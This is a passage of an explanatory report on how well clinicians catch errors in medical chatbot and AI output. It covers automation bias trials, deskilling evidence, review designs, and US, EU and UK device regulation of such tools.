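Chanda and colleagues use two measures of reliance, each with an ideal score of 100%. Relative AI reliance is the share of physicians' wrong answers that they changed to CORA's right one (110 of 171, or 64.3%). Relative self-reliance is the share of physicians' right answers that they kept when CORA was wrong (31 of 48, or 64.6%). A physician who always accepted CORA's answer would score 100% on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance, and one who never changed an answer would score the reverse.

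Physicians reached a right final answer in 31 of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. This rate differs from both measures above. Self-reliance leaves out the 44 decisions in which the physician and CORA were both wrong, and no physician reached a right final answer in any of those. When CORA was right, the final answer was still wrong in 67 of 644 decisions (10%). In 61 of those 67, the physician had kept a wrong first answer, so most were not strictly reversals.

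Physician review led to more errors than using CORA alone. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of the decisions, while physicians who had seen its answers were wrong in 17.4%, down from 29.2% without it. Review would be expected to add errors when the reviewers are less accurate than the tool, at least on exam questions. Specialists who were more accurate than CORA would presumably catch more of its errors.

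Distrust may explain some of the 61 wrong answers that physicians kept. Medical Economics describes "algorithm aversion", the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate. About three quarters of the studies on the topic found this aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

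The most worrying result in the CORA study is how often physicians gave up a correct answer when they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong one. They kept only 8 of 23 correct answers (35%) in those cases, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when they judged that no cited passage supported CORA.

Citations influenced physicians similarly when CORA was right. Physicians who had been wrong switched to CORA's answer in 77% of cases if they thought a passage supported it, and in 34% if they didn't. Following the citations was generally reasonable. On questions rated by three physicians, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 66% when they didn't. But a physician who learns that well-supported answers are usually right can easily be misled by a passage that covers the right disease or drug but doesn't prove the answer.

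The drop from 92% to 35% is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have read a passage generously because the answer had already persuaded them. To separate the citation's effect from the answer's, an experiment would have to show the same wrong answers with a good citation, an irrelevant one or none, assigned at random.

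The gain in accuracy is also hard to attribute to CORA. Every physician got a second look at the question, and no group used guidelines or a search engine instead. The researchers included only questions for which CORA's search had found enough material, which were less than half of the original set. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could host itself, and a stronger model would probably have made fewer errors for the physicians to catch.

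### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can also put errors into the advice on purpose. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For a randomly chosen half, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

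Physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given the unaltered advice. The flawed-advice group's leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference in diagnostic accuracy was 18 percentage points.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered the second group's scores by roughly 29 to 37 points on the other three. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

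The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to flawed AI advice. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, and no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved alone.

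The problem is older than chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

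Real AI tools may be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and a radiologist in a hospital has more at stake than one in an experiment. *Black Box Warning* does cite evidence from real care, a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or thin the blood. This suggests that clinicians caught about three quarters of the errors, in a diagnosis that they can check from a single strip of paper.

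Whether a clinician catches an error seems to depend a lot on how easy the output is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. Both findings apply to a primary care physician who asks a chatbot a specialist's question.

### The time it takes to check

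A careful check can use up the time the chatbot saved. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three physicians review 24 AI-drafted reports on how well chronically ill patients were following their treatment. A physician normally needs at least 15 minutes to write such a report. The interface put each section of the draft next to a chart of the relevant data to make checking easy.

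The physicians rated the drafts about as good as their own reports and changed only 8.3% of the content. They found one minor safety concern and no serious ones. Yet they reported no saving in time, rating the drafts 4.8 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant the same effort as writing by hand. Zhang and colleagues call this the "accountability paradox", in which the physicians checked every statement, however good the draft, because they were responsible for all of it.

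This was a small pilot, and the figure is the physicians' impression rather than a measured time. But the reason they give applies more widely. Suppose a physician spends ten minutes reading the patient's data and five minutes writing. A draft can save at most the five minutes of writing, minus the time to read and correct it. To save more, the physician has to read less of the data, and then can catch only the errors visible in the draft itself.

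In the trial at Northwestern Medicine, radiologists saved 15.5% of their time with AI drafts. The gain was modest because they still had to look at each X-ray. A hospital that reports much larger savings should check whether its clinicians have stopped reading some of what they are supposed to review.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task without the tool, but may get worse at it with less practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where an image detector, not a chatbot, marks possible polyps on the screen while the physician examines the bowel.

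In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from about three months before the introduction and three months after it. Physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. Each of the 19 physicians had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

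The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients. The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

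Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. The physicians may have kept the skill but paid less attention when the software was off. That would also be bad for patients, but easier to reverse.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using detection software. Experienced physicians found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced physicians, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Their rise from before to after disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, so these physicians had not learned anything lasting from the software either.

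The Norwegian trial is more convincing than the Polish study because its phases were planned in advance, but it doesn't refute that study. The trial used different software and counted polyps by size instead of confirmed adenomas, and most physicians did only 100 to 300 colonoscopies with the software. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that researchers need to confirm the effect and that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

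There seems to be no comparable evidence for chatbots. Barone and colleagues want long-term studies before anyone claims that LLMs improve or erode surgeons' expertise. Students may be at greater risk than experienced physicians, because they could start relying on a chatbot before they have learned to diagnose without one. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students did not reliably tell AI's helpful influence from its harmful influence, even after a lecture on AI's limits.

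Even a moderate loss of skill could make review raise the error rate instead of lowering it. With a model that errs in 5% of cases, the reviewer from the first example lowers the error rate to 4.6%. If that reviewer's catch rate dropped from 65% to 50%, the error rate after review would be 5.4%, higher than without review.

### Judging the case first

Researchers have tested two ways to improve the check in studies of chatbots: having clinicians judge the case before they see the output, and having a separate physician review the model's work. Evidence on three other methods (linked sources, abstention and a second specialist) is more indirect.

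Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the model's answer have their own opinion to compare with it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, physicians who answered first scored no better than those who saw GPT-4's analysis first. The physicians in the CORA study all answered first, but they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA contradicted it.

Barone and colleagues point out that writing down a first judgement can also make a clinician cling to it, which would fit the 61 wrong answers that physicians kept after CORA had given them the correct answer. Recording the judgement also adds paperwork in urgent cases. The clearest advantage is for the hospital, which can count corrections and harmful reversals only if it has a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the output.

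### Linking statements to evidence

Tavakoli and Kim's idea of linking each detail in a clinical history to its source could extend to the radiology report. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) describes a system that would tie each finding to a measurement, an outlined region of the image or an earlier scan, and warn the radiologist about unsupported claims. It would also record which model wrote each part of the report and who edited it. Kazemzadeh and Naderi work for a company in Dubai, and their design has had no clinical test.

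Normal findings often have no specific part of the scan to link to. A radiologist can click on "7 mm nodule" and see the nodule, but the only evidence for "no other nodules" is the whole scan.

The CORA results suggest that links can also do harm by making a wrong answer look verified. Explanations have a similar problem. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. When the model also explained its predictions, their accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

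Chanda and colleagues suggest that the system could warn the physician when its search found little, show whether a passage proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and require an explicit check before the physician changes an answer. These ideas are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether they help physicians catch a larger share of errors.

### Reviewing only the uncertain outputs

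If a model could reliably identify its doubtful cases, a clinician could review only those. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, with 8 among the 800 it rates as high-confidence and 42 among the 200 it rates as low-confidence. The reviewer again catches 65% of errors and changes 3% of right answers to wrong ones.

| What the reviewer checks | Outputs to review | Errors left in 1,000 |
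| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 50 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 46 |
| Only the unsure outputs | 200 | 27 |

Checking fewer outputs gives a better result here because the reviewer cannot wrongly change the 792 confident, correct answers. The reviewer also has five times as long for each output they check, which might raise the catch rate. But eight errors reach patients unchecked, so this is not supervision in the usual sense, and it would not be worth doing if those eight were the dangerous ones.

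Having the model decline uncertain cases also depends on its confidence tracking its accuracy. Chatbots made confident mistakes on Radiology's Last Exam, and on RadSaFE-200 they were almost equally confident in right answers and high-risk errors, which suggests that confidence often doesn't track accuracy. Barone and colleagues add that a fair test has to include the extra work and delay for the people who take over the declined cases.

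The approach looks more promising for specialised image models. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that reads microscope slides of lung tissue. The test covered 1,357 consecutive patients at a Chinese hospital and used confidence thresholds fixed in advance. According to its results, the hospital could have skipped a second review for 68.8% of biopsies and 83.0% of frozen sections, which pathologists read while the patient is still in the operating theatre. The model's precision above the thresholds was 100% for biopsies and 99.1% for frozen sections.

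This is a cautious way to use a model's confidence, because it would drop only the second check. Guo and colleagues calculated the savings but did not show what would happen if pathologists relied on the thresholds. In a separate trial, eight pathologists were right in 91.7% of readings with the model and 83.2% without it.

### Adding a second specialist

A second reviewer will catch some errors the first one missed, but will also change some more correct answers to wrong ones. Which effect is larger depends on the rule for making changes. The table assumes two reviewers who have the same rates as before and make their mistakes independently.

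| Model's error rate | After one reviewer | After two, if either can change the output | After two, if both must agree on a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| 3% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 1.8% |

If either reviewer can change the output, adding the second makes the results worse, because together they make almost 6% of the right answers wrong. If both must agree on a change, they catch fewer errors (42%) but make almost no right answers wrong. This rule also adds little work, since the second specialist only has to look at the outputs that the first wants to change, about one in 20 with the better model.

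No trial appears to have tested this rule on a chatbot's output. Two real specialists would share training and blind spots and read the same persuasive text, so the gain would be smaller than in the table. Requiring agreement could be dangerous in an emergency, where one physician who sees a serious error should be able to stop it at once.

The choice of reviewer matters too. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from image software. The predictions raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more, and this difference was about as large as the average gain. A reviewer who knows when to doubt their own reading is probably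 better at deciding when to overrule a model. However, the effect is small and disappeared in some of Martin's alternative analyses.

### A separate physician review

Google tested a fuller version of supervision, in which the AI system talks to the patient and a physician reviews the case later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called g-AMIE. It interviews the patient by text but must not give a diagnosis or personal advice, and a second program checks each message for advice before the patient sees it. It then writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician reads these alongside the full conversation, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up.

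The researchers ran 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, a group of early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and didn't know who had done the interview.

The researchers' automated grading marked g-AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Independent physicians also rated the reviewed cases higher when g-AMIE had done the interview. Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study.

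Review did little to improve the diagnoses. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and the other group's in 10. The formula predicts this pattern, since a reviewer with a good draft has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to make worse.

Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who don't normally interview patients by text while withholding their opinion. The 40% time saving comes from comparing two different studies. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases also took slightly longer than reviewing the other groups' cases, probably because its notes were wordier.

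A clinician who reviews the interview afterwards also can't ask the patient anything on the spot. Each scenario had ten warning signs that a good interviewer should ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them. That was more than either group of clinicians covered, but the reviewer still had no answer on more than a third. The reviewer could request a follow-up, but first had to notice that a question was missing.

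The diagnosis ratings may also undervalue the reviewers' edits. Reviewers often added an escalation, such as sending the patient for more urgent care. Getting one patient to hospital in time could matter more than making 13 lists of diagnoses slightly worse, but the study didn't measure harm in a way that would settle this.

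## When a chatbot counts as a medical device

How many errors a clinician has to catch depends partly on who tested the chatbot beforehand. The maker of a chatbot that counts as a medical device usually has to give a regulator or an outside assessor evidence that it works before selling it. Otherwise, the supervising clinician may be the first qualified person to test it on the task.

Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends first on its intended use, which is the purpose its maker states in the labelling, instructions and advertising. Software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment is in principle a medical device. A word processor isn't one, even if a surgeon uses it to plan operations.

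### The four conditions in US law

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the four conditions. The maker must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
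2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines;
3. to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Software that fails any one of these conditions remains a device. Under the condition on images, a mammogram counts as an image, but a radiologist's statement that it shows a suspicious lesion counts as medical information. A single blood glucose result is also medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern.

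The FDA recommends that makers meet the condition on independent review by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and explaining in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The output should also identify missing data. One of the agency's examples is a program that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It meets the condition because the clinician gets the full study reports and can see which studies best match the patient. A similar program for depression fails because it provides neither.

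An LLM has trouble meeting this condition because nobody can determine the reasons for an answer from its internal numbers. Retrieval helps, since the clinician can open the cited documents, but the model may have based its answer on something else. The models that recommended withdrawn drugs did so even though their search results mentioned the withdrawal.

### What the 2026 revision changed

Under the previous 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options failed the third condition. The FDA still reads the law this way, but as of 6 January 2026 it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

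Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute describes two resulting reversals in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. Software may now turn a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a specific diagnosis, or predict a patient's risk of future heart problems. Lotter thinks the first change "opens the door for many LLM use cases" but expects little effect on traditional radiology AI, which analyses images.

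Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that, since the revision, the urgency of a decision no longer counts under the third condition but still matters under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry can't review the basis for a recommendation. Software that predicts heart problems within the next 24 hours is therefore still a device. An LLM that reads finished radiology reports and flags critical findings is probably a device too, since the FDA's list of devices includes software that raises an alert for a life-threatening condition such as a stroke, even if the software uses no images.

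Observers disagree about how much has changed. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* calls the revision a significant relaxation, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says it is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The change matters a lot for text tools but hardly at all for image tools. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls it unusual that the FDA made such large changes without asking for public comment.

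The concession is also less secure than an exemption. Software that gives a single recommendation is still a device in the FDA's view, and the agency has said only that it doesn't plan to enforce the rules. It could start enforcing them without a new law.

The concession also fits chatbots badly, because the number of appropriate options depends on the patient, not the product. A chatbot that names a single diagnosis might be covered when a patient's symptoms have one plausible explanation, but not when they have several. The maker can't know in advance which patients clinicians will ask about. The guidance never mentions chatbots or LLMs and doesn't address this problem.

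### A pasted report, a CT image and a drafted report

When a physician pastes a CT report into a chatbot and asks what the findings suggest, the input is text, so it meets the condition on images. A chatbot sold to clinicians for this purpose could meet all four conditions if it offered several possible diagnoses and showed what they were based on. Hospitals could then buy it without FDA review. A general chatbot may not need the exemption, because it probably isn't a device if its maker offers it as an assistant for any kind of task and makes no medical claims.

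If the physician uploads the CT image itself, the chatbot's legal status depends on what its maker intends it for. A product sold for reading CT scans can't meet the condition on images, however well it explains its answers. A general chatbot accepts ordinary photos as well as CT scans. If its maker doesn't promote it for reading scans, one physician's decision to upload one doesn't make it a device.

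The biggest gap in the rules is that a company needs clearance to sell software that detects one abnormality on a chest X-ray, while a physician can ask a general chatbot about every abnormality on the same X-ray without any regulator having tested it for that. Chatbots do much worse on images than on text, so the gap affects one of the riskier uses. It is also unclear how far a maker can promote a chatbot's medical abilities while telling users not to rely on it for diagnosis.

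A product that drafts reports from images is a medical device by intended use, because its maker sells it for that purpose. In a similar example, the FDA says its new concession can cover software that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis, but not if the software also analyses the image to produce those findings.

Some products divide the work between several programs. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a tool, on sale since June, that drafts a report from the findings of other AI models chosen by the radiology practice. The FDA counts summaries of legally marketed detection software's output as medical information, so a maker could argue that the drafting step uses no image. However, in the FDA's example a radiologist has already looked at the scan and made the findings, whereas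 a chain of programs may produce the draft before anyone has looked at the scan.

### Which drafting products have clearance

Most radiology software reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Aidoc's First Read and two other drafting products now have breakthrough designation, which isn't a clearance.

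As of June 2026, the FDA had not authorised any of the new generative tools that draft reports from X-rays, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026). Radiology practices were already using some of them in research studies approved by ethics boards. Healthcare Dive reports that a narrower product, for breast ultrasound, received clearance in August. For comparison, the table also includes a chest X-ray detector described in *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

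| Product | What it does | US status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepHealth's breast ultrasound tool | Describes suspicious lesions and generates a report | Cleared in August 2026 |
| DeepHealth's Chest XRay | Detects and locates suspected abnormalities | Cleared in September 2026 |
| Cognita Chest X-Ray | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation in March 2026 |
| Aidoc's First Read | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation in June 2026, investigational |
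| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Drafts radiology reports | Breakthrough designation in November 2026, investigational |

The ultrasound tool was probably easier to test because it describes one type of finding in one organ, using features such as the lesion's shape and margin. DeepHealth studied the tool with 16 radiologists and says it improved sensitivity for breast cancer by 8% and cut reading time by 37%, but the company has not published the full results.

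A draft chest X-ray report can contain any of thousands of different findings, each with a location and a severity. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing every one would be "infeasible". Aidoc's designation covers only detecting and describing four life-threatening findings.

The FDA is paying Cognita $1.29 million to develop a better way of testing such drafts, in which a panel of LLMs grades reports from about a million examinations. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, explains that ordinary studies with human readers cover only a few hundred cases and miss rare problems. The panel will refer serious disagreements to radiologists, but this won't catch errors on which all the models agree. On RadSaFE-200, three models sometimes chose the same wrong answer. Cognita also has an interest in how the FDA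 judges drafting software, so someone else should validate the method too.

In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company reports that showing radiologists a draft report cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. The drafts also contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. Patients would benefit from these extra findings only if radiologists believed the draft. The company notes that only 16% of devices with a breakthrough designation have received marketing authorisation.

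### Two laws in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also defines a medical device by its maker's intended purpose, but it has no exemption for software whose advice a clinician can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent organisation (a notified body) has to assess it before it goes on sale. A text-only diagnostic chatbot could therefore enter US hospitals without regulatory review and still need a certificate in Europe. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose is also outside these rules.

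The EU's AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI products that need an outside assessment under the MDR. Manufacturers had hoped to avoid complying with both laws, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that they will have to under a political agreement reached on 7 May 2026. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) criticises the deal for exempting industrial AI, after pressure from Germany, but not medical devices.

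The MDR mainly concerns whether a device is safe and performs as its maker claims. The AI Act also covers human oversight of the device. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 25, a hospital that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose may take on the maker's duties.

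These duties won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The May agreement, called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. MedTech Europe counts the delay from August 2026, which was the Act's general starting date rather than the original date for AI in regulated products. The MDR's own requirements still apply.

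The other new date, 2 December 2027, applies to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that this group may include some medical devices, so the date could still matter to some hospitals. The most likely example is software for triaging emergency patients, which the Act lists explicitly.

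Even the August 2028 date may not hold for devices. The European Commission proposed a reform of the MDR in December 2025, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has kept most of the proposal. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members earn money from testing products, so they have a stake in the outcome.

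### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU law. Whether software counts as a device again depends on its maker's intended purpose. But much software that only informs a clinician's decision falls into the lowest class, and its maker can register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) without an outside assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

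The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so a text-only diagnostic chatbot can face less scrutiny there than in the EU. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

### Whether clinicians have the time and skill to review

The US exemption depends on the clinician's ability to check the software's advice, but the maker only has to intend to make checking possible. In its examples of software that qualifies, the FDA expects the clinician to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. Critics can argue that clinicians often lack that time or training, and that physicians in experiments have accepted wrong answers because a citation seemed to support them.

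The companies' own case for drafting software gives reason to doubt the assumption about time. Imaging Technology News cites a study in which patients' wait for a radiologist to interpret an outpatient scan more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. Radiologists that far behind will be tempted to check drafts quickly. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, asked in Palmer's article whether radiologists might dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre reports.

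The user's training is just as uncertain. The FDA's definition of a health care professional includes practical nurses, social workers and technologists as well as physicians. A maker is supposed to say who should use its software, but even an intended user may be unable to judge the studies behind an answer, for example a primary care physician who asks a specialist's question.

In its guidance, the FDA acknowledges automation bias and says that urgency makes it worse, which is why software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify. It advises makers to show the most relevant information first and says that some may need to test whether clinicians can use it. These precautions are sensible, but they are only recommendations. A test could also show that clinicians can find a source without showing that they would notice when it doesn't support the advice.

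Defenders of a broad exemption can also argue that the FDA must respect Congress's choice. Medmarc reports that Senator Bill Cassidy accused the FDA of departing from the Cures Act in its 2022 guidance. Defenders could also point out that clinicians use textbooks no regulator has tested. A textbook's mistakes are easier to catch, though, because thousands of people read the same text and can report them, while perhaps only one clinician will ever read the new advice a chatbot writes for each patient.

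For image software, the FDA refuses to rely on the clinician's check. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes a Harrison.ai petition to let makers skip 510(k) review for several types of radiology software under certain conditions. The RSNA objected that entirely new products could then enter clinical use without review. The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026. It noted that, over several years, it had put on hold every application it later cleared under one product code, for reasons including problems with performance testing or results. Many of those applicants already had similar software on the market.

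The petition claimed that radiologists readily notice changes that make such software less safe or effective. The FDA disagreed, because a patient's true condition may become clear only after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, for example, a physician may need a biopsy to find out whether the software's alarm was right.

The same reasoning applies to much text-based advice. A physician who reads a plausible but wrong diagnosis doesn't know the right one either, and may not find it by opening the cited guideline. US law treats text-based advice differently because Congress singled out software that analyzes images, not because text is always easier to check.

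## What clinicians, hospitals and developers owe the patient

When a chatbot's error harms a patient, people who ask who was responsible may mean who had a duty to do the task properly, who is answerable for the result, or who is legally liable. A radiologist, for example, has a duty to read a scan carefully. Whoever is answerable has to explain what happened and put right what they can, and whoever is liable has to compensate the patient. These can be different people. After a wrong report, the radiologist may have been careless, the head of the department may have to explain the error to the family, and an insurer may pay.

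### Whether answerability requires a check of every output

One premise of the argument for supervised use is that a person must answer for the decision. Hospital laboratories already meet this requirement without checking every result. A machine measures the potassium in thousands of blood samples, and staff test it by running control samples with known values. The laboratory's director answers for the results and can stop the machine. The person who answers for a system therefore has to know how well it works and have power over it, but doesn't have to read each output.

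Chatbots are harder to check with control samples than laboratory analysers are. A potassium analyser does the same job every time, so a few samples can reveal a fault. A chatbot may be good at one kind of question and bad at another, and a hospital can't test every question its staff might ask. The hospital could check the chatbot more reliably by restricting it to a narrow task, such as finding left-right errors in reports, and testing it on many cases with known answers.

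Being accountable for a decision about one patient also takes more than being accountable for a chatbot's overall performance. A patient who asks why the surgeon removed the whole thyroid rather than half wants reasons specific to their case. A manager who audits the chatbot can give its error rate but not those reasons. This is a good argument for having a surgeon review every plan, even if the review catches few errors, but a much weaker one for having a radiologist reread every field of a structured report.

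### Competence and verification

Clinicians owe the patient a competent check of the chatbot's output. A primary care physician can compare a summary with the notes, but may not be able to judge advice on a rare kidney disease, and should then ask a specialist instead of approving the advice because it sounds reasonable. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only within the scope of their licence. This is a loose test of competence, because a medical licence covers far more than any one physician does well.

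The reviewer also has to check a drafted reading against the images, a summary against the notes and a dose against the guideline. Two radiologists in Alabama, Asser Elkassem and Andrew Smith, wrote in April 2023 that radiologists would need to validate ChatGPT's report summaries, according to Morton's *Experts encourage oversight of ChatGPT for radiology applications*. They also wanted someone to check the summaries patients get from the chatbot, and accepted that this could reduce the efficiency gain.

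### Patient data and records of use

A clinician who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot gives those notes to the company that runs it. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (Fareed, Fatima and colleagues, 2025) compares the main privacy laws. The US law, HIPAA, limits how health organisations use and disclose patient data and requires them to report breaches. The EU's GDPR requires a lawful basis for using the data, such as consent, and gives patients rights to see, correct and erase it.

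US clinicians should enter patient data only into tools that their hospital has approved and whose maker has agreed to protect the data. OpenAI and Anthropic sell health care versions on such terms, but a personal subscription to ChatGPT or Claude doesn't meet HIPAA's requirements. Deleting a patient's name may not be enough, since a rare diagnosis and the date of an operation can still identify the patient. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* warns that physicians who violate HIPAA can face civil penalties, criminal charges and professional sanctions. Texas also requires hospitals and practitioners to keep electronic health records in the United States, even when a cloud company stores them, so a hospital there has to know where a chatbot's servers are.

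Clinicians should also record how they used the tool, including the model and its version, the input, the output and any changes they made. Without this record, nobody can tell after an error whether a false finding came from the model or the clinician. Texas has a strict rule of this kind for behaviour analysts, who must personally verify any treatment material that AI helped to produce and document the verification in the client's file (Manatt Health, *Health AI Policy Tracker*, 2026).

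### State laws on review and disclosure

California's AB 3030, reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), applies when a hospital, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to produce messages to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

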